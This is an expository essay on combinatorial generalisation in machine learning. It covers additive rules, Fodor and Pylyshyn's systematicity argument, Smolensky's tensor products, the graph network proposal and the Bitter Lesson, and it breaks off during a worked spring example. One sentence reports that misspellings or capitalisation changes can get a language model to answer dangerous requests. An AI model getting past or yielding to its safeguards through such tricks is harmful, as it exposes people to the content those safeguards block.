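# Combinatorial generalisation as a goal for machine learning, and the case for relational inductive biases

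## What it means to generalise by recombining known parts

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to handle a new case correctly when its parts are familiar but their combination is not. Someone who knows blue things and knows triangles can recognise a blue triangle the first time they see one. Many papers call this ability compositional generalisation. Machine learning researchers study how far learned programs have it and where it comes from. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes it as "constructing new inferences, predictions, and behaviors from known building blocks". The paper's 27 authors, most of them at DeepMind, argued that it "must be a top priority for AI".

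### A thousand scenes, 28 numbers

Suppose a shop sells printed tiles that each show one object in one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions, and a learner has to predict the price of each tile. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different tiles. A lookup table stores one price per tile, so it needs all 1,000 prices and can't predict the price of a tile that nobody has entered.

Now suppose that the price is a sum, so much for the colour, so much for the shape and so much for the position:

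price = b + u(colour) + v(shape) + w(position)

Here b is the price of a reference tile, for example a red square on the far left, and u, v and w are the surcharges for departing from red, from square and from far left. The surcharges for red, square and far left are zero by definition, which leaves nine unknown surcharges per attribute and 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28 unknown numbers in all. Twenty-eight tiles are enough to find them: the reference tile, nine that differ from it only in colour, nine only in shape and nine only in position. If the red square on the far left costs 5, a blue square there costs 7, a red triangle there costs 6 and a red square on the far right costs 9, then a blue triangle on the far right costs 5 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 12. The same method gives the prices of all 972 tiles outside these 28.

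*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case for classifiers that add up a separate score for each attribute. With m attributes of d values each, there are d^m combinations, but their scores depend on only m(d − 1) + 1 free numbers. Six attributes of ten values give a million combinations and 55 free numbers, and the gap widens quickly as scenes gain more attributes or values.

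The 28 tiles have to be well chosen, though. If we ignore position and the learner sees warm colours only on angular shapes and cold colours only on round ones, then raising every warm surcharge by 3 and lowering every angular surcharge by 3 changes no price in the training examples, but it raises the predicted price of a warm round tile by 3. The examples therefore don't determine which prediction is right. Mahajan and colleagues prove that an additive rule extends exactly as far as the seen combinations connect through shared values. For the thousand scenes, their bound on the average number of examples needed is about 126 when the examples are chosen at random, because some add nothing to what earlier ones have already fixed.

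### Systematicity and productivity

The same words can fill different roles in a sentence, and the older argument about recombination began with this fact. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn made that argument against neural networks as a theory of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", a pattern called systematicity. A system that stores the first thought as separate symbols, saw(John, Mary), can represent the second by simply swapping the names. A network may store the whole sentence as one pattern of activity in which John is not a separable part, and then nothing guarantees that it can also represent the second sentence.

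Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a miniature language to show that systematicity in this sense requires more than correct behaviour. The language has two names, a and b, and one relation, R, which together give four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stores all four as a list can handle each of them, but the list does not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. Likewise, the full table of 1,000 tile prices is complete, but no rule guarantees that it is. Most of the experiments in machine learning measure behaviour on new combinations, which is called combinatorial generalisation. A good test score does not show whether the network's design explains that behaviour.

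Even when judged only by behaviour, systematicity comes in degrees. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) revive a scale that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in the 1990s. A learner with weak systematicity can handle "Mary loves John" if Mary appeared as a subject and John as an object somewhere in its training sentences. A learner with strong systematicity can also handle a word in a role it never had in training, such as a name used as a subject after appearing only as an object.

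Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any seen before, such as a sentence with three nested clauses after training on sentences with at most two, or a scene with more objects than any in training. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity provides no productivity, because a sentence longer than any seen before must put at least one word in a new position.

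### Networks, training and held-out tests

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a neural network that processes a sequence of items such as words. Each layer computes how strongly every item should draw on every other, then updates each item with the resulting mixture.

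A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so its training accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has learned to generalise. Researchers therefore test it on held-out cases, usually chosen at random so that training and test cases come from the same source. This measures in-distribution generalisation. With many photographs of each of the 1,000 tiles, a random split would leave some photographs of practically every tile in the training set, and a network that had memorised 1,000 answers would pass. Vegner and colleagues find the same weakness in one split of SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands with their meanings. With 98% of the commands withheld at random, every test command without a conjunction still occurred in the training set about eight times on average.

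To test recombination, an experimenter has to withhold whole combinations from the training data. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the standard example, in which a model trains on blue rectangles and green triangles and is tested on blue triangles. The test cases have zero probability under the training distribution, so the test is out-of-distribution, but in a restricted way, because each value is familiar and only the pairing is new. A value outside the trained range poses a different problem. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the two problems separately in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. After training on three quarters of the combinations of size and position, the models drew the requested size 99.7% of the time for unseen pairings of familiar values.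 For sizes outside the trained range, the figure was 21.8%.

Their colour-and-shape experiment resembles the tile example. The number of training images stayed at about 15,000 while the variety of combinations changed. This variety is called coverage, meaning how fully the training examples show each part in different positions and combined with different parts. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on the missing combinations was near 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. Adding more images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain.

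The 28-number count applies to additive rules, which a network need not learn. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove that two combinations per value are enough when a network's internal code for an image is the sum of a code for each attribute. They also trained an ordinary image-recognition network on six of the nine combinations of three values with three values, where an additive rule needs only five. Accuracy was near 100% on those six, but recognition of coloured digits fell by around 78% on the missing combinations. In a harsher test with three of the nine combinations, quadrupling the number of images barely helped. This is not very surprising, because with one partner per value the two attributes always vary together, and more images of the same combinations cannot separate their effects.

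### Inductive bias

The six-combination case shows why data alone may not be enough. In training, each colour occurs with only two of the three digits, so the rule "this colour never goes with that digit" always holds, but it is wrong for every picture in the test. A network that relies on this rule can score as well in training as one that has learned colour and digit separately. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

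Fitting a line to points is the simplest example. Endless curves can pass through ten points on a graph, including a ninth-degree one, as long as no two points are directly above each other. A learner that considers only straight lines has to find just two numbers, a slope and a height, and two points are enough if there is no noise. As Battaglia and colleagues note, ordinary line fitting assumes that a straight line plus random noise produced the data. The learner gives up flexibility and in return needs fewer examples. This is a bad trade if the true relation is curved, because the learner can only fit a straight line, even to a million points on a circle.

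The additive price formula is a bias of this sort. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes how a model that only adds up one value per part generalises perfectly where the true answers are sums, but on other tasks cannot even reproduce its training examples. One such task is to output 1 if two items are the same and 0 if they differ. Under any additive rule, the answers for (A, A) and (B, B) must add up to the same total as the answers for (A, B) and (B, A), because both totals contain the same four contributions. The correct totals are 2 and 0, so no additive rule can get all four answers right.

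Making a model more flexible can improve its fit to the training data without improving its generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld also analyse kernel models, a mathematically simpler stand-in for neural networks, which can fit any training data by storing an extra value for each pair of parts in it. For a new pair, the model has no stored value and predicts the sum of the parts. An inductive bias therefore has to suit the task to be useful, and this additive bias suits only some tasks.

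A neural network's inductive bias can come from the layout of its connections, a penalty on large weights, or the training procedure. Battaglia and colleagues focus on relational inductive biases, their term for constraints on which entities interact in a learner's computation and how they interact.

### Entities, relations and rules

"Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks" uses three terms: entity, relation and rule. An entity is a thing with attributes, such as a brick with a size and a mass. A relation is a property that holds between entities, such as "heavier than". Relations can have attributes of their own, as in "more than X times heavier than", and can depend on the surroundings. For example, whether a stone falls with greater acceleration than a feather depends on whether there is air. A rule is a function that maps entities and relations to other entities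 and relations. One example is "Is entity X heavier than entity Y?", which takes any two objects as its arguments.

If each tile holds two objects, there are 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, possible scenes if the order of the objects matters. Whether the first object is to the left of the second depends only on their positions, and there are only 100 ordered pairs of positions. A learner that applies one "left of" rule to every pair of objects therefore has 100 cases to get right, and unfamiliar colours and shapes don't affect the result. A network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer makes almost no assumption of this kind. Any input can affect any output, so the network has to learn from the training examples that colour is irrelevant to "left of".

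### Three separate questions

The ability to recombine known parts matters because training data is unlikely to cover nearly every case worth handling, as the number of possible combinations grows much faster than datasets do. Uselis and colleagues point to LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images in which plausible pairings such as "melted apple" are rare or missing.

Combinatorial generalisation could be valuable and still be a poor direct target for research if it arises as a by-product of larger models and more varied data, or if work on it draws effort away from something more useful. Evidence that current systems fail on new combinations shows that they lack this ability, but not that a dedicated research programme is the best way to develop it.

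Battaglia and colleagues thought that relational biases built into the architecture were an essential ingredient of human-like intelligence, with learning supplying the rest. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, give evidence that designers may not need to build in this structure. They composed artificial tasks from reusable modules and trained plain fully connected networks on a fraction of the possible tasks. When there were enough training tasks and the networks were large enough, they also solved the held-out tasks, provided that the training tasks covered the modules well. Someone can accept this result and still think recombination is the right goal, to be reached through better data instead of special architectures.

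## The arguments for and against making it a central goal

The case for making combinatorial generalisation a research goal rests on two arguments. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 about what kind of system the human mind is, whereas Battaglia and colleagues argued in 2018 about what AI researchers should work on. The later paper cites the earlier one but leaves open whether people think in the inner symbolic language that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended, so either argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

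### The argument from systematicity

The target in 1988 was connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units. The rival theory, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called Classical, holds that thinking operates on structured symbols, roughly as a computer program does. Both camps accepted that the mind has internal states that stand for things in the world. They disagreed about whether the state for a complex thought has parts. The argument runs as follows:

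1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain this pattern. It isn't enough for the theory to allow it.
3. In a symbol system the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so the pattern follows.
4. In a connectionist network nothing ties the state for one thought to the state for the other, so the pattern does not follow.
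5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except in the sense that a network might run the symbol system, as a chip runs a program.

An older argument for symbols was based on productivity. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected it because people cope badly with nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses, and said limited memory makes the first sentence hard. They then set productivity aside because systematicity led them to the same conclusion without assuming anything about what people could do with unlimited memory.

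Premise 1, that thought is systematic, is an empirical claim. They supported it by comparing knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is in this position. (Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since someone can know the word "cat" and not "deciduous conifer".) They extended the claim to animals. An unsystematic animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They called whether such animals are common an empirical question and were "prepared to bet" that they are not.

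Not everyone accepts the premise that human thought is systematic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), by Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, reports that a common reaction to the argument was that people are less systematic than it assumes. *Systematicity redux* (2009) mentions critics who denied that thought is systematic and others who claimed not to understand the idea, and defends the premise by spelling out what it means. The premise looks safe for swapped roles in short sentences, but it is much less clear how far it extends beyond them.

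Premise 2 is about what counts as an explanation. A connectionist could choose to build only networks in which every unit for aRb comes with a unit for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this and answered that the connectionist must also explain how nature produces only such networks. A symbol system was the only mechanism they knew of that would do this.

### Behaving systematically and explaining why

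The four-sentence language of Goodale and Mascarenhas (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb) shows what premise 3 adds. A system that stores sentences as a list can hold any of 16 selections of them, counting the empty one. A system that has the relation R and builds each sentence by putting a name on either side of it can reach only four of these selections: nothing if it has no names, aRa if it has only a, bRb if it has only b, and the whole language if it has both. If every speaker turns out to have all four sentences, the symbol account explains why nobody has only three, whereas under the list account each complete speaker is a coincidence.

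A symbol system can have gaps too. If a rule allows only a on the left, the system forms aRa and aRb but never bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this but reply that the restriction makes the system more complex and would need its own justification, which is why they say that symbol systems are systematic "by default". Premise 3 is therefore a claim about which systems are simplest, which is weaker than a guarantee of systematicity. They also accept that a brain might store such a small language as a list, since that is probably the most efficient way, but the completeness of the list would still need explaining.

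Machine learning researchers usually aim only for correct behaviour, but explaining that behaviour is also useful in practice, because a test can sample only a small share of the possible combinations. A good score is evidence about the untested combinations, but a reason why the network must treat all values alike would cover them directly.

### Can a network have parts in its thoughts?

Premise 4, that networks offer no explanation, has drawn the most replies. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that the case for it is too broad because it also applies to networks that implement symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such networks are possible, and networks can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as long as its memory is finite. Their argument starts from a network with one unit per concept and extends the result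 to all networks in a brief remark, without exempting those that implement symbol systems. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and then, reminded of the Earth, says that she meant every planet except the Earth.

Chalmers locates the mistake in the step from networks with one unit per concept to all networks. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" each have a fixed unit, switching on the three units gives the same pattern for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". But a network can also represent a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and that pattern can vary with the concept's role. Chalmers considers a more charitable reading, on which the 1988 argument concerns every system without symbolic parts, and objects that this reading assumes what it should prove. His criticism works well against the claim that networks cannot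 represent composed thoughts, but less well against the claim that they don't have to, and he says himself that role-dependent patterns allow composition without guaranteeing it.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, designed a representation that does guarantee it. His work on tensor products began as a response to the 1988 paper, as Smolensky (1990) says in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The shorter account by Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, divides a structure into roles, such as subject and object, and fillers, such as John and Mary. Each role and each filler is a list of numbers, or vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the one by every number in the other, an operation written ⊗. It then adds up the results for all the pairs:

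structure = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leave the verb out for simplicity. Each binding gives a grid of two rows and two columns, one unit per cell:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "John saw Mary" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
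| Sum: "Mary saw John" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

Adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) for both sentences, losing the difference between them. The grid preserves that difference, and the network can recover the parts from it. To find the subject, the network multiplies each row by the subject vector entry by entry, adds the products and divides by 2. For "John saw Mary" this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for John. For "Mary saw John" it gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is the vector for Mary.

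All four units help represent both people, so no unit represents John alone. The recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The multipliers are simple here because the role vectors are at right angles, and they are less simple when the vectors are not. Two numbers per role can keep two roles apart, but a third role would start to blur with them. A larger structure degrades the representation gradually instead of running out of slots.

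Any filler can combine with any role by the same multiplication, so a network of this design that can represent "John saw Mary" can also represent "Mary saw John". That answers premise 4, at least for representation. Smolensky accepted premises 1 and 2, and the guarantee comes from structure that the designer chose. His view on whether structure has to be built in was therefore closer to that of his opponents than to that of the connectionists who wanted to leave everything to learning.

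Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, posed a dilemma in reply. If connectionism can't account for systematicity, it fails as a theory of cognition. If its account relies on processes that are sensitive to the parts of a representation, it merely describes how to implement a symbol system. Smolensky rejected the second half of the dilemma. He argued that a network that only implemented a symbol system would be just as brittle as that system, whereas his networks would process the whole grid at once, weighing many soft constraints in parallel. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still argued that Smolensky's solution doesn't work. Hadley noted that Fodor and McLaughlin's argument depends on a demand for lawlike necessity, and that if they are right, probably no existing connectionist system would pass. Several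 other models had appeared by 1994, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

The dilemma is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants a rival to the symbolic theory, but its second half is not a problem for an AI researcher. A network that learns from data and handles new combinations would be a complete success for AI, even if it turned out to implement a symbol system.

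Some connectionists objected that the theorist shouldn't be solving this problem, because a network with the right learning rule would find its own representations, as a child does. Smolensky gave five answers. Two were that the learning rules of 1990 were too weak for the job, and that researchers wanted to experiment with complex language without waiting years for better rules. These two no longer apply, because large language models have since learned to represent language without anyone designing the representation. Two more were about keeping contact with existing linguistics and with the theory of computation. The remaining answer, which holds up best, was that even if a network learns to represent sentences, someone still has to explain how it does so, and watching much simpler networks had not been enough to explain them.

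### The argument of the 2018 position paper

Battaglia and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as premises, but it can take this form:

1. People generalise by recombining known parts, and they can do so because they represent the world as entities and relations.
2. Deep learning, meaning training networks of many layers, has trouble with complex language and scenes, with structured data, with transfer beyond the training conditions and with learning from little experience.
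3. These weaknesses all call for combinatorial generalisation.
4. Deep learning succeeded with little built-in structure because data and computing power had become cheap.
5. Built-in structure and learning are compatible, and each makes up for what the other lacks.
6. So researchers who want human-like abilities should make combinatorial generalisation a top priority and combine structure with learning to reach it.

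Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. For the first, the paper draws on cognitive science. People judge whether a haphazard stack of objects will stay up, plan a trip to an unfamiliar city from familiar routines such as flying and eating at an Indian restaurant, and draw analogies by matching the relations in two different domains. These examples show that people recombine what they know. The claim that they do so using representations of entities and relations is a theory, though a good deal of research supports it.

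Premise 2 was a fair summary of the criticism in 2018, but Griffiths and colleagues credit larger networks, more data and new training techniques with improvements in reasoning, learning and language since then. An argument based on current weaknesses becomes less convincing as systems improve, unless the improvement turns out to come from recombination.

Premise 3 is the least secure, and only one sentence supports it. Transfer beyond the training conditions includes cases that are not recombination, such as drawing an object at a size outside the trained range, because recombining trained values can't produce a new size. Learning from little experience may also depend on other biases, such as a preference for simple rules.

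Premise 4 weakens the conclusion. Battaglia and colleagues call it "a rational choice" to give up efficient use of data for flexibility when data is cheap, and they cite machine translation, which worked very well without explicit parse trees. This implies that built-in structure helps most where data is scarce or expensive. Premise 5 is a prediction about engineering that experiments can test. They argue for it by analogy with biology, where nature and nurture work jointly, and call the choice between hand-engineering and learning from raw data a false one.

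### The Bitter Lesson

A year later Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. He argued that general methods that can use more computation overtake methods that rely on human knowledge in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Far more of it becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search, while most computer chess researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

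Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which building in knowledge helps at first, progress levels off, and a breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning. He says designers should not build in "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". This directly conflicts with the 2018 proposal, because a network designed around entities and relations assumes that there are objects.

Sutton objects to building relational structure in, and to some extent to working on it directly, since researchers who spend time on human knowledge have less time for general methods. He doesn't dispute the value of recombination. He wants agents "that can discover like we can", which would presumably recombine what they know.

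The essay itself contains a partial reply, since Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small detector at every position in an image. This builds in an assumption about space, and Battaglia and colleagues count convolution as a relational inductive bias. The history is therefore evidence against building in specific knowledge, such as chess strategy or the anatomy of speech, but it leaves some room for general constraints on how a network computes. Graph networks fall somewhere between the two, because their designers assume that entities and relations exist but let the network learn how to represent them and what follows from them.

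Data is the other weak point in the analogy. A Go program can generate training examples by playing against itself, but there is no obvious equivalent for learning a language from speech. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child is exposed to 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for a large language model. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, where they describe Sutton's view as the prevailing orthodoxy. The gap is a good reason to study how people learn from so little data, but it doesn't show that a capable system needs built-in structure, because trillions of words were available for training.

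### Is human-likeness the right target?

Battaglia and colleagues recommend combinatorial generalisation as a way to achieve human-like abilities, so a researcher who has no interest in such abilities has no reason yet to accept that recommendation. One might object that if a system is useful, it hardly matters whether it works as people do. In chess, the researchers whose methods lost to brute-force search in 1997 complained accurately that it "was not how people played chess", but this made no difference to the result.

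The best reply is that possible combinations outnumber the examples in any dataset, so any person or machine that has to act in a varied world will meet new ones. Human psychology then plays a smaller part in the argument. It shows that a learner with limited experience can recombine what it has learned, and it suggests one way of doing so, though there may be others.

The goals of human-likeness and recombination can even conflict. People take shortcuts that depart from strict rules, and Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained to reproduce human answers capture this variety better than purely symbolic models do. World knowledge interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. Such errors are desirable in a psychologist's model of human reasoning but not in a program that checks contracts. Goodale and Mascarenhas also distinguish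 the two goals, objecting that no matter how closely a model imitates human answers, the imitation would not answer a challenge about the system that produces them.

### Idioms and other exceptions

Recombining known parts can also give wrong answers. Someone who knows only what the words "man", "kicked" and "bucket" mean will not work out that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died. If much of language and the world is like this, a learner that always recombines will make many mistakes.

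Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that idioms are exceptions that support their case. Systematicity requires words to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur, and it fails exactly where idioms break this rule. For example, understanding "kicked the bucket" doesn't help with "kicked over the bucket". They also argue that there are fewer exceptions than it seems. On their account, "good" means the same in "good book" and "good rest", even though its meaning appears to change: in both, the thing satisfies our usual interest in such things. We can therefore know that a good flurg satisfies the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

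They had a sharper argument against the idea, which they attributed to Smolensky, that a word's meanings in different contexts merely resemble each other. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this inference is valid only if "slower than" is the same relation in both premises. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, yet "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

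This is a strong case for fixed meanings wherever such inferences work, but it leaves open how much of language behaves this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are. Battaglia and colleagues hedge similarly, writing that the world is compositional, "or at least, we understand it in compositional terms". A network that assumes reusable parts will predict the world better if the world has them. If only our understanding has them, the assumption may help the network to model people but mislead it about everything else. A sensible target is therefore a learner that recombines parts where they contribute the same thing in each combination, and learns the exceptions separately. This favours biases that data can override.

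### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

An old argument holds that people combine ideas freely, that only symbol systems can do this, and that the mind is therefore a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks undermine the second premise. They write that networks now show comparable abilities when held to the same empirical standards as people. In text generated by GPT-2, an early language model, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and language models generally follow the rules of syntax in novel text. The paper attributes the change to scale and to training that rewards recombination, including meta-learning, and not to new architectures alone.

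Griffiths and colleagues see a role for symbols. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problem well, while networks give an increasingly complete account of the procedure. This still rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 conclusion, which was about the mind's actual representations and processes. Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that a gap remains between networks and people. For example, misspellings or a change of capitalisation can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it should refuse.

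Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, hold that the challenge still stands, and Goodale and Mascarenhas agree. Both papers criticise a meta-learning experiment whose first author, Brenden Lake, also co-wrote "Whither symbols", and both found unsystematic errors in the trained network. These errors refute any claim that the network is perfectly systematic, but evidence from one small network and one training method can't establish that no neural network is systematic. The evidence on the other side is also limited. Griffiths and colleagues remark that talking to a language model doesn't bring "piecemeal cognition" to mind, but they acknowledge that this is anecdotal.

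Woydt and colleagues' more useful contribution is to state what would count as success. A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict the 1988 paper, because learning, instead of the architecture, would then supply the enforcing mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. One systematic network would not be enough, because the 1988 paper allowed that networks can implement symbol systems.

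Griffiths and colleagues suggest a possible source for such a mechanism. Neural networks learn from data generated by symbolic systems such as languages and programs, and human experience is full of those systems too. Perhaps any learner exposed to enough of this material becomes systematic. But Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic as well, and an animal that has never been exposed to language can't have learned systematicity from it. If they were right, the explanation must include something else, such as the structure of the physical world or of the animal's brain.

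Both sides now want researchers to look inside trained networks. Woydt and colleagues want architectures whose representations people can inspect, because tests of behaviour alone cannot show whether a representation has parts. Griffiths and colleagues want experiments that alter a network's internal states and observe the effect. These experiments might find an ordinary symbol system inside the network, or nothing that resembles symbols, but they expect something in between.

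## How graph networks build in assumptions about entities and relations

Every neural network layer makes some assumption about which inputs can affect each other. The graph network, which Battaglia and colleagues proposed, extends this practice.

### What ordinary layers assume

A fully connected layer, in which every input unit affects every output unit, assumes the least. Each connection has its own weight, so a layer that takes a picture of 10 × 10 pixels and has 100 output units needs 10,000 weights. Learning to detect a corner at the top left of the picture doesn't help the layer detect the same corner at the bottom right.

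A convolutional layer applies the same small rule everywhere, so a rule that looks at 3 × 3 pixels needs only nine weights, however large the picture is. The layer assumes that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears, which suits photographs. A recurrent layer makes a similar assumption about time. It reads a sequence step by step, and at each step the same rule combines the new input with a running summary of the earlier ones. Battaglia and colleagues compare these layers with their own design as follows:

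| Layer | Entities | Which entities interact | Assumption | What can change without changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Units | All with all | Weak | Nothing |
| Convolutional | Grid elements, such as pixels | Neighbours | Nearness matters | Position in space |
| Recurrent | Time steps | Each with the one before | Sequence matters | Position in time |
| Graph network | Nodes | Those that an edge joins | Whatever the graph specifies | Order of nodes and edges |

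Pixels lie on a grid and words come in a sequence, so a designer can fix in advance which elements interact. The planets of a solar system and the atoms of a molecule have no such layout. Their relations differ from one case to the next, and any order in which a program lists the planets or atoms is arbitrary.

### Five planets in 120 orders

Suppose a fully connected network has to predict the centre of mass of five planets. It takes the planets as a list and uses different weights for each position. The same five planets can be listed in 5! = 120 orders, and in the worst case the network has to learn each order separately. With ten planets there are 3,628,800 orders. The network may generalise across orders anyway, but its design doesn't ensure that it will.

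The usual formula for the centre of mass avoids the problem. It takes mass × position for each planet, adds up the results and divides by the total mass. For a mass of 1 at position 0 and a mass of 3 at position 4, this gives (0 + 12)/4 = 3, whichever comes first. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, prove that this recipe is quite general. A function of a set ignores order exactly when it has the form

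ρ(Σ φ(x))

where φ processes each item separately, Σ adds up the results and ρ processes the total. Their proof covers items from a countable range of values. For arbitrary real numbers they could prove it only for sets of a fixed size.

A single total isn't enough to predict where each planet will go next, because each planet feels different forces. The outputs now have to follow the order of the inputs, so that swapping two planets on the list swaps their predictions. Battaglia and colleagues use this formula:

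x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the state of planet i, meaning its mass, position and velocity. The function g takes the states of two planets and computes the pull of planet j on planet i. The sum adds all the pulls on planet i, and f computes the planet's next state from its current state and that total. With five planets, a program calls the same g for all 20 ordered pairs.

A fully connected network would need a separate copy of g for every pair. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) explain in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* that such a network has to learn n² identical functions but runs once per scene, whereas the shared function has to be learned only once but runs n² times. Sharing g therefore requires fewer training examples but more computation.

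Some pairs can be left out of the calculation. If each of five planets has four moons, there are 25 bodies and 600 ordered pairs. Ignoring the pull between moons of different planets leaves 280. The sum for each body then includes only the bodies that affect it, and a list of which bodies affect which is a graph.

### The parts of a graph network

A graph in this framework has three parts, written G = (u, V, E). V is the set of nodes, each with attributes vᵢ, such as a ball's position, velocity and mass. E is the set of edges, each with attributes eₖ, such as a spring's stiffness. Each edge runs one way, from a sender node to a receiver node, so a spring that pulls on both its ends needs two edges. Two nodes can also share several edges, for instance one for a spring and one for a magnetic force. The global attribute u describes the whole system, for example the gravity that acts on all the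 balls.

The basic unit of computation, called a block, takes a graph and returns a graph with updated attributes. It has three update functions (φ), for edges, nodes and the whole graph, and three aggregation functions (ρ), each of which turns a set of results into one. The block applies them in six steps:

1. **Update each edge** from its own attributes, its receiver vᵣ, its sender vₛ and the global attribute: e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, vᵣ, vₛ, u).
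2. **Collect the updated edges that point to each node:** ēᵢ = ρᵉᵛ(E′ᵢ), where E′ᵢ is the set of those edges.
3. **Update each node:** v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ēᵢ, vᵢ, u).
4. **Collect all the updated edges:** ē = ρᵉᵘ(E′).
5. **Collect all the updated nodes:** v̄ = ρᵛᵘ(V′).
6. **Update the global attribute:** u′ = φᵘ(ē, v̄, u).

The update functions are usually neural networks, whose weights are learned in training. The aggregation functions are fixed operations such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. They must accept any number of inputs and give the same result regardless of the order of those inputs, which rules out division, for example. The order of the six steps is a convention, and a designer can also start with the global attribute and finish with the edges.

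Graph networks build in the assumptions that an edge marks a direct influence and a missing edge means there is none, that the order of nodes and edges doesn't matter, and that one rule applies to all edges and another to all nodes. Training determines what those rules are.

### One step by hand

A chain of balls shows the steps in numbers, with hand-written functions in place of learned ones. Balls A, B and C lie at rest on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, each with mass 1. One spring joins A to B and another joins B to C. Both have constant 2 and rest length 1, and one step covers 0.1 units of time. The functions are:

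- Edge function: the force on the receiver is 2 × (distance − 1), directed towards the sender.
- Aggregation: add up the forces on each ball.
- Node function: new velocity = old velocity + 0.1 × net force, then new position = old position + 0.1 × new velocity.

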